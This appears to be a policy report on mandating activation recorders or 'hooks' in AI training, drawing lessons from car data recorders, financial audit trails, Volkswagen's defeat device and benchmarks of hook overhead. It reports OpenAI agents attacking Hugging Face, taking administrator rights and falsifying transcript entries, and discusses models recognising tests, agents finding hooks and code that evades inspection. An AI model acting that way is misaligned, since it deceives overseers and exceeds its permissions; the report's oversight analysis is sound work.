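Car makers installed event data recorders in America without a general mandate. In 2006 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, issued a rule (49 CFR Part 563) that applies only to cars fitted with one. It specifies what the recorder must store, including the car's speed and use of the brakes in the seconds before a crash. The manufacturer must also make sure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. The rule has applied to cars built since September 2012.

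NHTSA proposed in December 2012 to make recorders compulsory, then dropped the idea in February 2019 because more than 99% of new light vehicles already had them. The computer that fires the airbags needs most of the same measurements, so storing them added little cost. In December 2024 the agency issued a rule extending the recorded period before a crash from five seconds to 20.

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. Drivers can't switch them off. The data must be anonymous, and national authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. In the United States, by contrast, a 2015 statute says the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent or a court order to access them.

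A modest hook requirement could follow the model of Part 563. Some developers already run probes on their commercial models to detect misuse. A regulator could standardise the format of the probes' readings and require a tool that lets an inspector read them, without requiring any developer to install probes. However, a developer could escape the rule by removing its probes. Car makers did not have that option because their recorders were part of the airbag systems, which they were not going to give up.

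### Unalterable records in finance

Financial regulators have had to deal with firms that might want to alter their records. Under Rule 17a-4, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to preserve records, mostly for three or six years. When the SEC first allowed electronic storage, in 1997, it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers complained for years that this forced them to keep a second copy of everything in a system they used for nothing else.

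In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, effective January 2023, that lets brokers use ordinary storage if the system keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and the system must be able to recreate the original record. The SEC took a quarter of a century to make this move from a design standard towards a performance standard.

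Neither form of storage can preserve records that never enter the system. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business admitted that its employees had discussed company business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 other firms for similar failures. An AI developer could likewise keep perfect logs of its official training system while running a second, unlogged one, and an inspector who looked only at the logs would see nothing wrong.

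### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest attempt at continuous recording is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database designed to track every order in American shares and options from its origin through each change to its execution or cancellation. The SEC decided to build it after the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the US derivatives regulator needed almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to piece together records that different exchanges kept in different forms.

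The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the database now takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. SEC staff used it in 2021 to explain the frenzied trading in GameStop shares.

The central database has cost far more than the SEC forecast. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost at most $55 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was about $249 million. Firms also have to pay for their own reporting systems, and the SEC had estimated the annual cost to the whole industry at $1.7 billion.

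Privacy caused a separate dispute. The original plan would have stored investors' names, addresses and social security numbers alongside their trades. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020. Opponents sued in a Texas federal court in April 2024, arguing among other things that the database amounts to an unreasonable search of people not suspected of wrongdoing. In February 2025, the SEC exempted firms from reporting names, addresses and years of birth.

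In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on who pays for the database. It found that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their entire share of the cost on to brokers, and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The duty to report remained, but the legal basis for funding the database was still unsettled fifteen years after the flash crash. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already ordered a review of the whole system.

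Continuous recording of activations resembles the audit trail more than a flight recorder, because it would generate enormous volumes of data, most of which nobody would ever examine, and a central store would be an obvious target for thieves. Every regulator can interpret the audit trail's entries, such as an order to buy 100 shares at $20, but the same isn't true of activations.

The EU relied more on standardised records held by firms and trading venues. Its main law on securities markets, MiFID II, in force since January 2018, requires them to keep order data for five years and give it to regulators on request. They must also report completed transactions by the end of the next working day. The rules required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, while one second was enough for trades agreed by voice. Without synchronised clocks, a regulator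 could not tell whether an order on one exchange came before or after a price change on another.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The main outside investigation of an AI incident so far had few of these advantages. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigation worked.

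Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the review. The investigators first went to OpenAI's offices on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. They had agreed on two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

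The seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

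Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts included the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered the investigators' questions in some depth. But the investigators had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, and they could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

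OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions the report points out. The NTSB can investigate a crash without an invitation, but METR's investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledges that this affected some of their decisions on drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings.

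### What a recorder would have added

A good recorder would have filled several gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for single actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A rule like the one on traders' clocks would have made the estimates unnecessary.

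Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that the investigators had slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the main message board. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some entries. The known falsifications were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out others that were harder to detect. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack. A recorder outside the agents' reach would have dealt with all of these problems without storing any activations.

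Activations could have provided a partial check on the agents' motives, which the investigators inferred largely from chains of thought. Chains of thought may not fully reflect what drives a model's behaviour. The investigators also had so much text that they delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and activations could have partly checked that too.

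But nobody needed to record those readings in July, because an investigator with the text and the model's weights could choose a few suspicious passages and compute the activations again, apart from small numerical differences. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, the whole set held 6.5 billion tokens, or about 26 gigabytes of text. Storing the output of one layer for all of them, at 8,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, would take 104 terabytes, which is 4,000 times as much. The encrypted model presumably still exists, but the investigators lacked permission to use it.

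Only legal powers could have given investigators that permission, or the right to choose their questions, stay as long as the work required and publish without the company's approval. OpenAI has said, for example, that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Both fell outside the agreed review period, however good the records may have been. To learn how the behaviour developed in training, investigators would need the power to ask and a set of saved weights from the months before.

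The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that shortly before its agreement with OpenAI, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further and called for access like the NTSB's, required by law if companies will not grant it voluntarily. The reader has a point, because OpenAI was unusually cooperative, as the investigators say, and another company could have refused to let them in.

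### Do activations meet the conditions?

Compulsory logging has worked best where investigators already knew how to read the record. They could interpret data on airspeed, braking and share orders before any regulator required it to be logged, but they do not know how to read raw activations. Probe scores are easier to interpret, but a regulator would have to specify the probe, the layer and the threshold, and might have to revise all three for each new model.

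The successful schemes were also cheap compared with the activity they recorded. A few thousand dollars for a recorder is trivial next to the price of an airliner, and car makers had already paid for the sensors. The Consolidated Audit Trail was far too expensive to meet this standard but still produced useful evidence. High cost therefore need not be fatal, though it gave opponents a strong case in court. Storing every activation from a frontier training run would be much worse value for money, but storing a small sample, or only probe scores, might not be.

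A recorder that works in a loop also needs a clear event to stop it. Crashes are obvious, but AI incidents can go unnoticed for weeks. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A 25-hour loop would have erased the evidence from May long before anyone looked for it. The law might not have required the company to stop the loop either, since the break-in did not count as a critical safety incident in California.

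Airlines and AI developers also differ in how much control they have over their records. Airlines own their recorders but cannot easily edit them, and the NTSB can seize them. AI developers own the software, the storage and often the only tools that can read the data, and their AI agents may also be able to alter the files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that AI providers still have no standard way to disclose evidence to outside investigators. The EU has partly solved this problem with its right of access, but the United States has not.

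Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, which would include activations. This is sound advice for most evidence, but less so for activations, because investigators can recalculate them. If a developer kept a finished model's exact inputs, weights and software version, it would preserve nearly everything a hook could have recorded, at a small fraction of the cost. A rule requiring developers to keep those three items would be much like the rule for flight recorders, and inspectors could attach their hooks afterwards.

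Activations from training are harder to recalculate, because a developer cannot save the weights from every step. Recalculation also can't stop an incident while it happens. A flight recorder can't either, but a hook can feed a probe that raises an alarm. The best argument for running hooks all the time is therefore that they might warn someone, and a developer could provide that warning without storing the activations.

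## What do emissions rules show about software that cheats an inspection?

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Every car also had a legally required diagnostic system, which did not expose the cheating. An AI developer required to build in introspection hooks would have the same opportunity to cheat, because it would write the software that inspectors examine.

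### What counts as a defeat device

The US Clean Air Act forbids anyone from making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" an emission control, if they know or should know it will be used that way. The ban covers garages and parts dealers as well as car makers.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves new models, has a more technical definition. It starts from the "auxiliary emission control device", any element of design that senses something such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. Modern engines need many of these. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, quote the rule's four exceptions:

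- the official test already substantially includes those conditions;
- the vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device works only in emergency vehicles.

Makers applying for approval must also list every auxiliary device on the car, justify each one and state what it senses, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the EPA can reject a justification in light of current technology and refuse approval. If the agency investigates a design, the maker must show that it contains no forbidden strategy. Volkswagen left its test-detecting software off the list, which was a breach in itself.

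The European Union's Regulation 715/2007 uses much the same language. Article 3(10) defines a defeat device as a design element that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter and reduces the effectiveness of the emission controls in normal use. Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions for engine protection and safe operation, engine starting, and conditions that the test substantially includes. But European manufacturers did not at first have to list their devices when they applied for approval, so they could decide for themselves that an exception applied.

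After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, on average by a factor of more than six, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The carmakers didn't deny that their software reduced emissions controls, but they said it was exempt, usually because it protected the engine.

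The EU Court of Justice has since greatly narrowed that exception. In December 2020 it held that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not ordinary wear or the gradual clogging of parts. In July 2022 it considered software that ran the controls at full strength only between 15°C and 33°C, although much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. The court held that a maker may reduce the controls only to avert an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger people while the car is moving. It added that a device that would reduce them for most of the year never qualifies.

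### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

In an official test, the car stands on rollers and a driver follows a published speed profile. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because every laboratory uses the same profile, software can check whether a journey matches it. Contag and colleagues reconstructed how Volkswagen's software did this, under a function that its documentation calls the "acoustic condition":

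1. When the engine starts, the software checks the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. The limits are so wide (−50°C to 140°C for the coolant, for example) that almost any start passes, and the car goes into its clean test mode.
2. The software then tracks how far the car has gone and how much time has passed since it first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compares these figures with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment in a particular test.
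4. When the car strays outside a pair of curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the journey. Once it has ruled out every test, it switches to normal driving mode.
5. Other parts of the engine software read the result and choose their settings accordingly. These settings include how much fuel to inject and how much exhaust gas to feed back into the engine.

A car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway covers about 18 kilometres in ten minutes, a distance that takes 31 minutes in the city test, so it would depart from that test's distance-time curves early in the journey. The software could safely mistake ordinary driving for a test, because the car would only keep its emissions low for longer, but switching to normal mode during a real test would have exposed the company.

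Volkswagen had an engineering reason to cheat. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, but the rules required it to last 120,000.

The company kept improving the software. Early versions had no distance curves, and later ones had five, seven and finally ten pairs. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software ruled out certain tests. California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen by then.

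Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Volkswagen's supplier, Bosch, rather than Volkswagen, wrote this code, and that Volkswagen turned it on by setting the values in the curves. They also found a simpler device, again in Bosch software, in the Fiat 500X. It cleaned the car's NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time most official tests are over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and strictly speaking this device did not detect one, because it only timed how long the engine had been running.

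### How outsiders found it

The ICCT, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what three diesel cars emitted on American roads. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five California routes that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

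*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one of three cars emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third generally met it but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain route. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

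In California's official laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.043. This made it hard to blame the road results on a broken car, which would have failed in the laboratory too. But three cars were a small sample, and the engineers warned against general conclusions. They did not yet know that software caused the discrepancy.

Regulators waited more than a year for Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested the cars again and found that the update had done little. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

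Once researchers knew what the cheating looked like, they could find it quickly. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for pairs of distance curves and compared the curves with the published tests. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 software versions it successfully analysed, and in 333 of those at least one of the curves was active. The average analysis took less than two minutes. But the researchers relied on technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared online, and their program could not detect the Fiat's timer.

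### Why the on-board diagnostics showed no fault

American law has required on-board diagnostics in new cars since the 1990s. These systems monitor the parts that control emissions, store a fault code when one fails and turn on the "check engine" light. Thompson and colleagues checked all three cars with a scanning tool before the road tests and found no fault codes.

The catalysts, valves and sensors all worked, but the software directed them to do less on the road. Diagnostic systems of that generation looked mainly for failed parts and generally did not compare a car's actual emissions with the legal limit. The maker also programmed the engine computer that ran both the emission controls and much of the diagnostics, so even a better check would have depended on the maker's honesty.

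Hooks could fail in the same way. If a rule required developers to show that their hooks were installed and returning numbers, regulators could confirm that the equipment worked, but not that the numbers came from the same training process developers run outside inspections.

### What regulators changed

Europe had begun work on road testing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) reported road measurements from 15 diesel cars, and nearly all the European data came from members of the group that was drafting the new test. The EU applied road limits to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, a concession to manufacturers that it later reduced. In the United States, the EPA could already test cars in any conditions of normal use, and it told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would do so.

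Researchers also developed ways to detect cheating without access to the code. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a seven-step method based entirely on testing the vehicle. ICCT researchers tried it on two Mercedes-Benz cars.

Since 2021, all new cars in the EU have also had to record their real fuel consumption. The European Commission collected these figures from hundreds of thousands of cars and found in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official ratings. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official ratings.

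The EU's next set of standards, Euro 7, goes further by requiring each car to have an on-board monitor that checks its emissions in use and can send the results to authorities. Makers must also protect the emission controls and the monitor against tampering. The timetable adopted in 2024 applies these duties to new models of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to every new car and van a year later. Lorries and buses follow in 2028 and 2029. The monitor is the closest thing in emissions law to a hook that runs all the time, though it measures a quantity with a legal limit.

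Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Including repairs, buybacks and compensation, the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers and sent two to prison. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car.

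### America's retreat from criminal enforcement

In January 2026 the US Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over tampering with diagnostic software and to drop pending ones. CBS News reported that this could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. The order mainly benefits companies that sell or install aftermarket devices, which many truck owners buy for extra power. The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed emissions controls from some 550,000 diesel pickups over a decade.

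The change followed a dispute over the Clean Air Act, which makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under the act. A jury convicted Tracy Coiteux, a body-shop owner, on eleven counts in 2024. Coiteux argued on appeal that the act does not require anyone to maintain on-board diagnostics, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*. EPA lawyers disagreed, but the Justice Department adopted a view similar to Coiteux's before the court ruled. In March 2026, the parts company Rudy's Performance Parts had its probation ended early and its unpaid criminal fines lifted, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026).

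Civil enforcement remains. *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that only 17 of the 189 defeat-device cases the EPA finalised from 2020 to 2023 were criminal. The ban on manufacturers' own defeat devices also remains. But in *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, the White House has since asked the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles.

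In July 2026 the EPA also proposed removing a safeguard from diesel trucks. Many trucks need a urea-based fluid to clean their exhaust, and their software cuts engine power if the tank runs dry. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), environmental groups estimate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total NOx emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reports that the proposal was still not final in mid-November.

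A hook requirement would need clearer drafting than the Clean Air Act. It should state that developers must keep the hooks working throughout training and that disabling one is an offence. Otherwise, a developer could escape the penalty by arguing that the law doesn't "require" the hook. Even with clear drafting, a government could choose not to enforce the rule.

### Could a law ban defeat devices in training code?

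No published proposal for such a ban has come to light, but emissions law supplies most of the wording. The hard part is separating cheating from ordinary engineering. Suppose a developer's training code contained this:

```
if a hook is attached:
    batch = next(reviewed_data)       # harmless text
else:
    batch = next(all_data)
```

This is a defeat device in the plainest sense, since the inspector would record a model learning from data chosen for the inspection. Now suppose it contained this instead:

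```
if a hook is attached:
    output = plain_attention(batch)   # slower; stores the scores
else:
    output = fused_attention(batch)   # faster; never stores them
```

This code also detects the hook and behaves differently, but it does so because the inspector could not otherwise see the attention scores. The two versions calculate the same thing, apart from rounding. Even honest developers could not comply with a law that banned every difference.

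A workable law could therefore forbid any code or setting that detects a hook or an inspection and responds by changing the training data, the readings, or the weight updates by more than a stated rounding tolerance. It should mention settings because Volkswagen cheated by filling in values in somebody else's code. Developers would also have to list and justify every branch of code that depends on a hook, as car makers list their auxiliary devices. An inspector could then penalise a developer for an unlisted branch without proving that the branch had done any harm.

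Exceptions would need the same care. A developer might say that it turns hooks off for 95% of training to protect its chips or keep the run stable. European car makers made much the same argument about their engines, and the courts took years to reject it. It would be better for the law to limit how often an exception can apply from the start.

### What would correspond to a road test?

An inspector could pick a short stretch of a training run after it has run and repeat it. If the developer had saved the weights at steps 10,000 and 10,020, the inspector could load the earlier set, train for 20 steps on the recorded data with no hooks attached, and compare the result with the later set. A large difference would suggest that the developer had used other data or code. The stretch must be short because tiny rounding differences grow as training goes on. The inspector would also need technical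 proof that the saved records describe what the chips ran.

Inspectors could give a finished model something closer to a real road test. They could buy the service without identifying themselves and compare its answers with those from the official evaluation. This would reveal a difference in behaviour but not the values computed inside the model.

The West Virginia engineers did their tests for less than $70,000 and didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can obtain a car and drive it. A frontier training run happens once, inside a private data centre, and nobody outside can repeat it without the developer's records and a great many chips. A law would have to compel developers to give independent investigators similar access.

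They also had an instrument that did not depend on Volkswagen's software. NOx leaves the exhaust pipe whatever the engine computer reports, and the law sets a limit in grams. Activations exist only inside the developer's machines, and an inspector can read them only through software. No regulator has set a limit for them, and nobody knows what the limit should be. A ban on defeat devices depends less on having a limit, because an inspector can compare two runs without understanding what the numbers mean. But a regulator who proved that a developer had falsified its readings might still be unable to tell whether the true ones were dangerous.

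The analogy is weakest when nobody programmed the cheating. Bosch's engineers programmed the acoustic condition, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model may learn during training to recognise a test and behave better in it, without any engineer intending this. Searching the source code would not reveal the behaviour, because it is spread across the model's weights. Terms such as "element of design" fit learned behaviour badly, and developers might be unable to comply with a strict ban. Requiring them to look for such behaviour and disclose what they find would be more realistic.

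A test prompt can contain clues that it is a test, just as Volkswagen's software could detect that a car was in a laboratory because the steering wheel stayed still. A passive hook is harder to detect because it leaves the calculation unchanged, so nothing in the model's input or activations reveals it. An AI agent that can read the files on the machine where it runs might still find the hook there.

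## Can hooks run inside a frontier training system at acceptable cost?

A hook requirement would cost developers money mainly by slowing training and adding storage. For example, a training run on 50,000 chips for 90 days would use 108 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported rental costs equivalent to $2 per chip-hour for its V3 model in 2024, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the chips would cost $216 million, and each 1% of slowdown would add about 22 hours and $2.2 million. A developer might accept a 1% slowdown to comply with the law, but would fight a slowdown of 40%.

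### Why ordinary hooks are slow

An AI chip receives one small program after another from the host, an ordinary processor in the same machine. If the next program arrives late, the chip sits idle. To avoid the wait, engineers record a long sequence of these programs once, so the chip can replay it without the host. NVIDIA calls such a recording a CUDA graph. Compilers also merge neighbouring programs so intermediate results stay in the chip's fastest memory.

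An ordinary PyTorch hook interferes with both methods. The hook is a Python function that runs on the host, so the chip has to stop replaying its sequence whenever the hook fires. If the hook then copies activations to the host's memory, the chip usually waits for the copy as well. Yu and colleagues timed single steps of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary hooks added 114% to the step time when the model was reading a prompt and 117% when it was writing an answer. A variant of their own software that relied on Python callbacks added 22% and 64%, nearly all of it because the computation ran more slowly.

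In JAX, the compiler usually turns the whole training step into one program, so an outsider often has no module boundary to attach a hook to. The developer would normally have to write any extra output into the model code before compiling it.

Fused kernels cause a different problem, because they never store the attention scores. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention head (one of many units that compute attention in parallel) has a table of 67 million scores, one for each pair of tokens. FlashAttention, the most common fused kernel for attention, works through the table in small blocks, keeping running totals and discarding each block.

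An engineer who needs the attention scores can switch to a slower kernel, rewrite the fast one, or recompute the scores later. The vLLM Hook plug-in from Ko and colleagues saves the queries and keys, the two sets of numbers from which the model computes the scores, and then recomputes the scores for a few chosen heads.

Training engineers have already met this difficulty. They like to track the largest raw attention score, because a value that grows out of control can ruin a training run. Huang and colleagues write that reading it from a production kernel requires either invasive changes or extra computation, and they call both unacceptable in a large run. That seems too strong, since they also report that the developers of Kimi K2, a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, tracked this value. FlashAttention already keeps a running maximum, so an engineer can make it output that one number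 with far less overhead than outputting the whole table of scores.

### A faster hook

Yu and colleagues built a system called DMI-Lib to copy out activations without stopping the chip. It uses their HookPoint module and works as follows:

1. HookPoint runs as a native chip operation instead of a Python function, so it can form part of the recorded sequence. When the chip reaches it, the chip copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory and carries on.
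2. The reserved area is a ring buffer, a block of fixed size in which new copies reuse the space of old ones that have already left. A second, much smaller ring holds a note for each copy, giving its position, its length and whether it is complete.
3. A program on the host keeps checking the notes. Once enough copies are ready, it moves them to the host's memory in a batch while the chip goes on computing.
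4. The host attaches a label to each copy, showing which request, tokens and hook it came from. The host can prepare these labels in advance because it knows which hooks are going to fire.
5. Other programs on the host then sort the copies and write them to a database.

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on one NVIDIA H100 chip with three open models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models answered requests from real chatbot conversations. With seven hooks per layer (224 to 280 in all), ordinary PyTorch hooks added 47% to the running time on average. NNsight, a research library for examining models, added 62%. DMI-Lib added 3.6% on average and at most 6.8%. With one hook per layer and two more at the end of the model, DMI-Lib added 1.9%.

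If those percentages carried over to the hypothetical training run, ordinary hooks would add 42 days and $101 million, and DMI-Lib would add about three days and $8 million. But they may not carry over, because the tested models were only answering prompts and were far smaller than frontier models.

The ring buffer also uses memory, which is even scarcer in training than in inference. With a two-gigabyte ring, the largest batch that the compiled 14-billion-parameter model could handle fell from 124 requests to 116.

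DMI-Lib slows down when activations arrive faster than the link to the host can transfer them. Yu and colleagues provoked this by switching on 325 hooks, including hooks on the attention scores of a slower, unfused kernel, while the model only read prompts. Running time rose by between 575% and 726%, depending on the size of the ring buffer. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. When they let the software skip some requests instead of waiting, one such slowdown fell from 692% to 56%, but the record was incomplete. A law requiring continuous recording would therefore have to specify whether the software may drop records when the link is overloaded, and which ones.

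Even a hook that only reads can slightly change the values a model computes. It may stop the compiler from merging the steps on either side, so that the chip rounds a value it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. In DMI-Lib, hooks in most positions left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it slightly when the model used 16-bit numbers. A training run with those hooks would therefore not exactly match the same run without them.

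### Other measurements from models in use

The older version of vLLM Hook did much worse in the same tests. With just one request arriving per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. Ko and colleagues released a redesigned version in November 2026 that builds the copying into the CUDA graph by default. They report "a small decoding overhead" but give no figure. The new version still supports ordinary PyTorch hooks, but only in a slower mode without the graph.

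Hooks add almost no overhead if an operator needs only one layer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gao detected no delay for a single request, which had a forward pass of about 26 milliseconds. With eight requests at once, the delay was 0.067%. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe that reads the activations, but a simple probe adds very little.

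These results apply more directly to reinforcement learning than to other stages of training, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers, often with the same software that serves customers. Some of the behaviour that most worries inspectors, such as the OpenAI agents' use of unauthorised message boards, appeared during this stage.

### What happens when thousands of chips share a model

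A hook on one chip copies only the numbers on that chip, and which numbers those are depends on how the developer splits the work across chips.

In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a copy of the whole model and processes different texts. The chips average their gradients before changing the weights. The hooks in dattri-LLM, the library by Liu and colleagues, fire before the averaging, so each chip records only the gradients of its own texts. This helps an inspector trace an effect to particular texts, but an inspector who wants the gradient that changed the model must combine the records from every chip.

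Larger models also need their weights split across chips. In a common PyTorch method called FSDP, each chip stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest as needed. Liu and colleagues found that hooks on the gradients of individual parameters don't fire under this method, and their library has to use a different signal to detect the end of the backward pass. A developer could install hooks in good faith, switch to FSDP and end up with gaps in the record.

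Developers can also split the arithmetic inside a layer across chips, or give each group of chips a different set of layers. If eight chips share a layer that produces 16,384 numbers per token, a hook on one chip may copy only 2,048 of them. With either method, an inspector needs a map of which chip held what. DMI-Lib labels each record with its chip's place in the arrangement, so someone can join the pieces later without the chips exchanging extra data during the run. On two and four chips, DMI-Lib slowed a 14-billion-parameter model by 1.7% to 3.3%.

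Liu and colleagues likewise let each chip write its own files, and their software merges the indexes when someone reads the data. They captured gradients from models of up to 110 billion parameters on four chips, but with the weights fixed rather than during a training run. They timed an actual training loop while fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model, and each step went from 89 to 146 milliseconds. That 64% increase includes scoring every example and discarding the worse half, and they describe the capture itself as adding almost no overhead.

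*Traceprop* (2026) describes a way to record gradients with less overhead. Its lightest form stores a two-kilobyte summary for each training example and slows training by 0.30% to 1.08% on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. However, this form tracks only the model's last block and cannot extend to earlier blocks.

### Measurements from large training runs

Developers publish some overhead figures for much larger systems, but these cover summary statistics, not raw activations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a training job on 4,096 chips that produces nearly 6 million messages per step, containing measurements such as gradient size. If the chips had paused to combine these measurements, each step would have taken about twice as long. Instead, each chip sends its measurements to a separate server and continues training, which reduces the delay to about 100 milliseconds per step.

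The developers of Beam had the same trouble on about 6,000 chips. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team tracked activation statistics, the router's choices and the size of the gradients and weights in each layer. The conventional method, which combines the figures one by one, took around 15 seconds each time, so the team limited collection to once every 100 steps. It then wrote its own system, which took about one second, and began logging every ten steps. This adds an average of about 100 milliseconds per step. In the imaginary run, where a step lasts 7.8 seconds, that would slow training by 1.3%.

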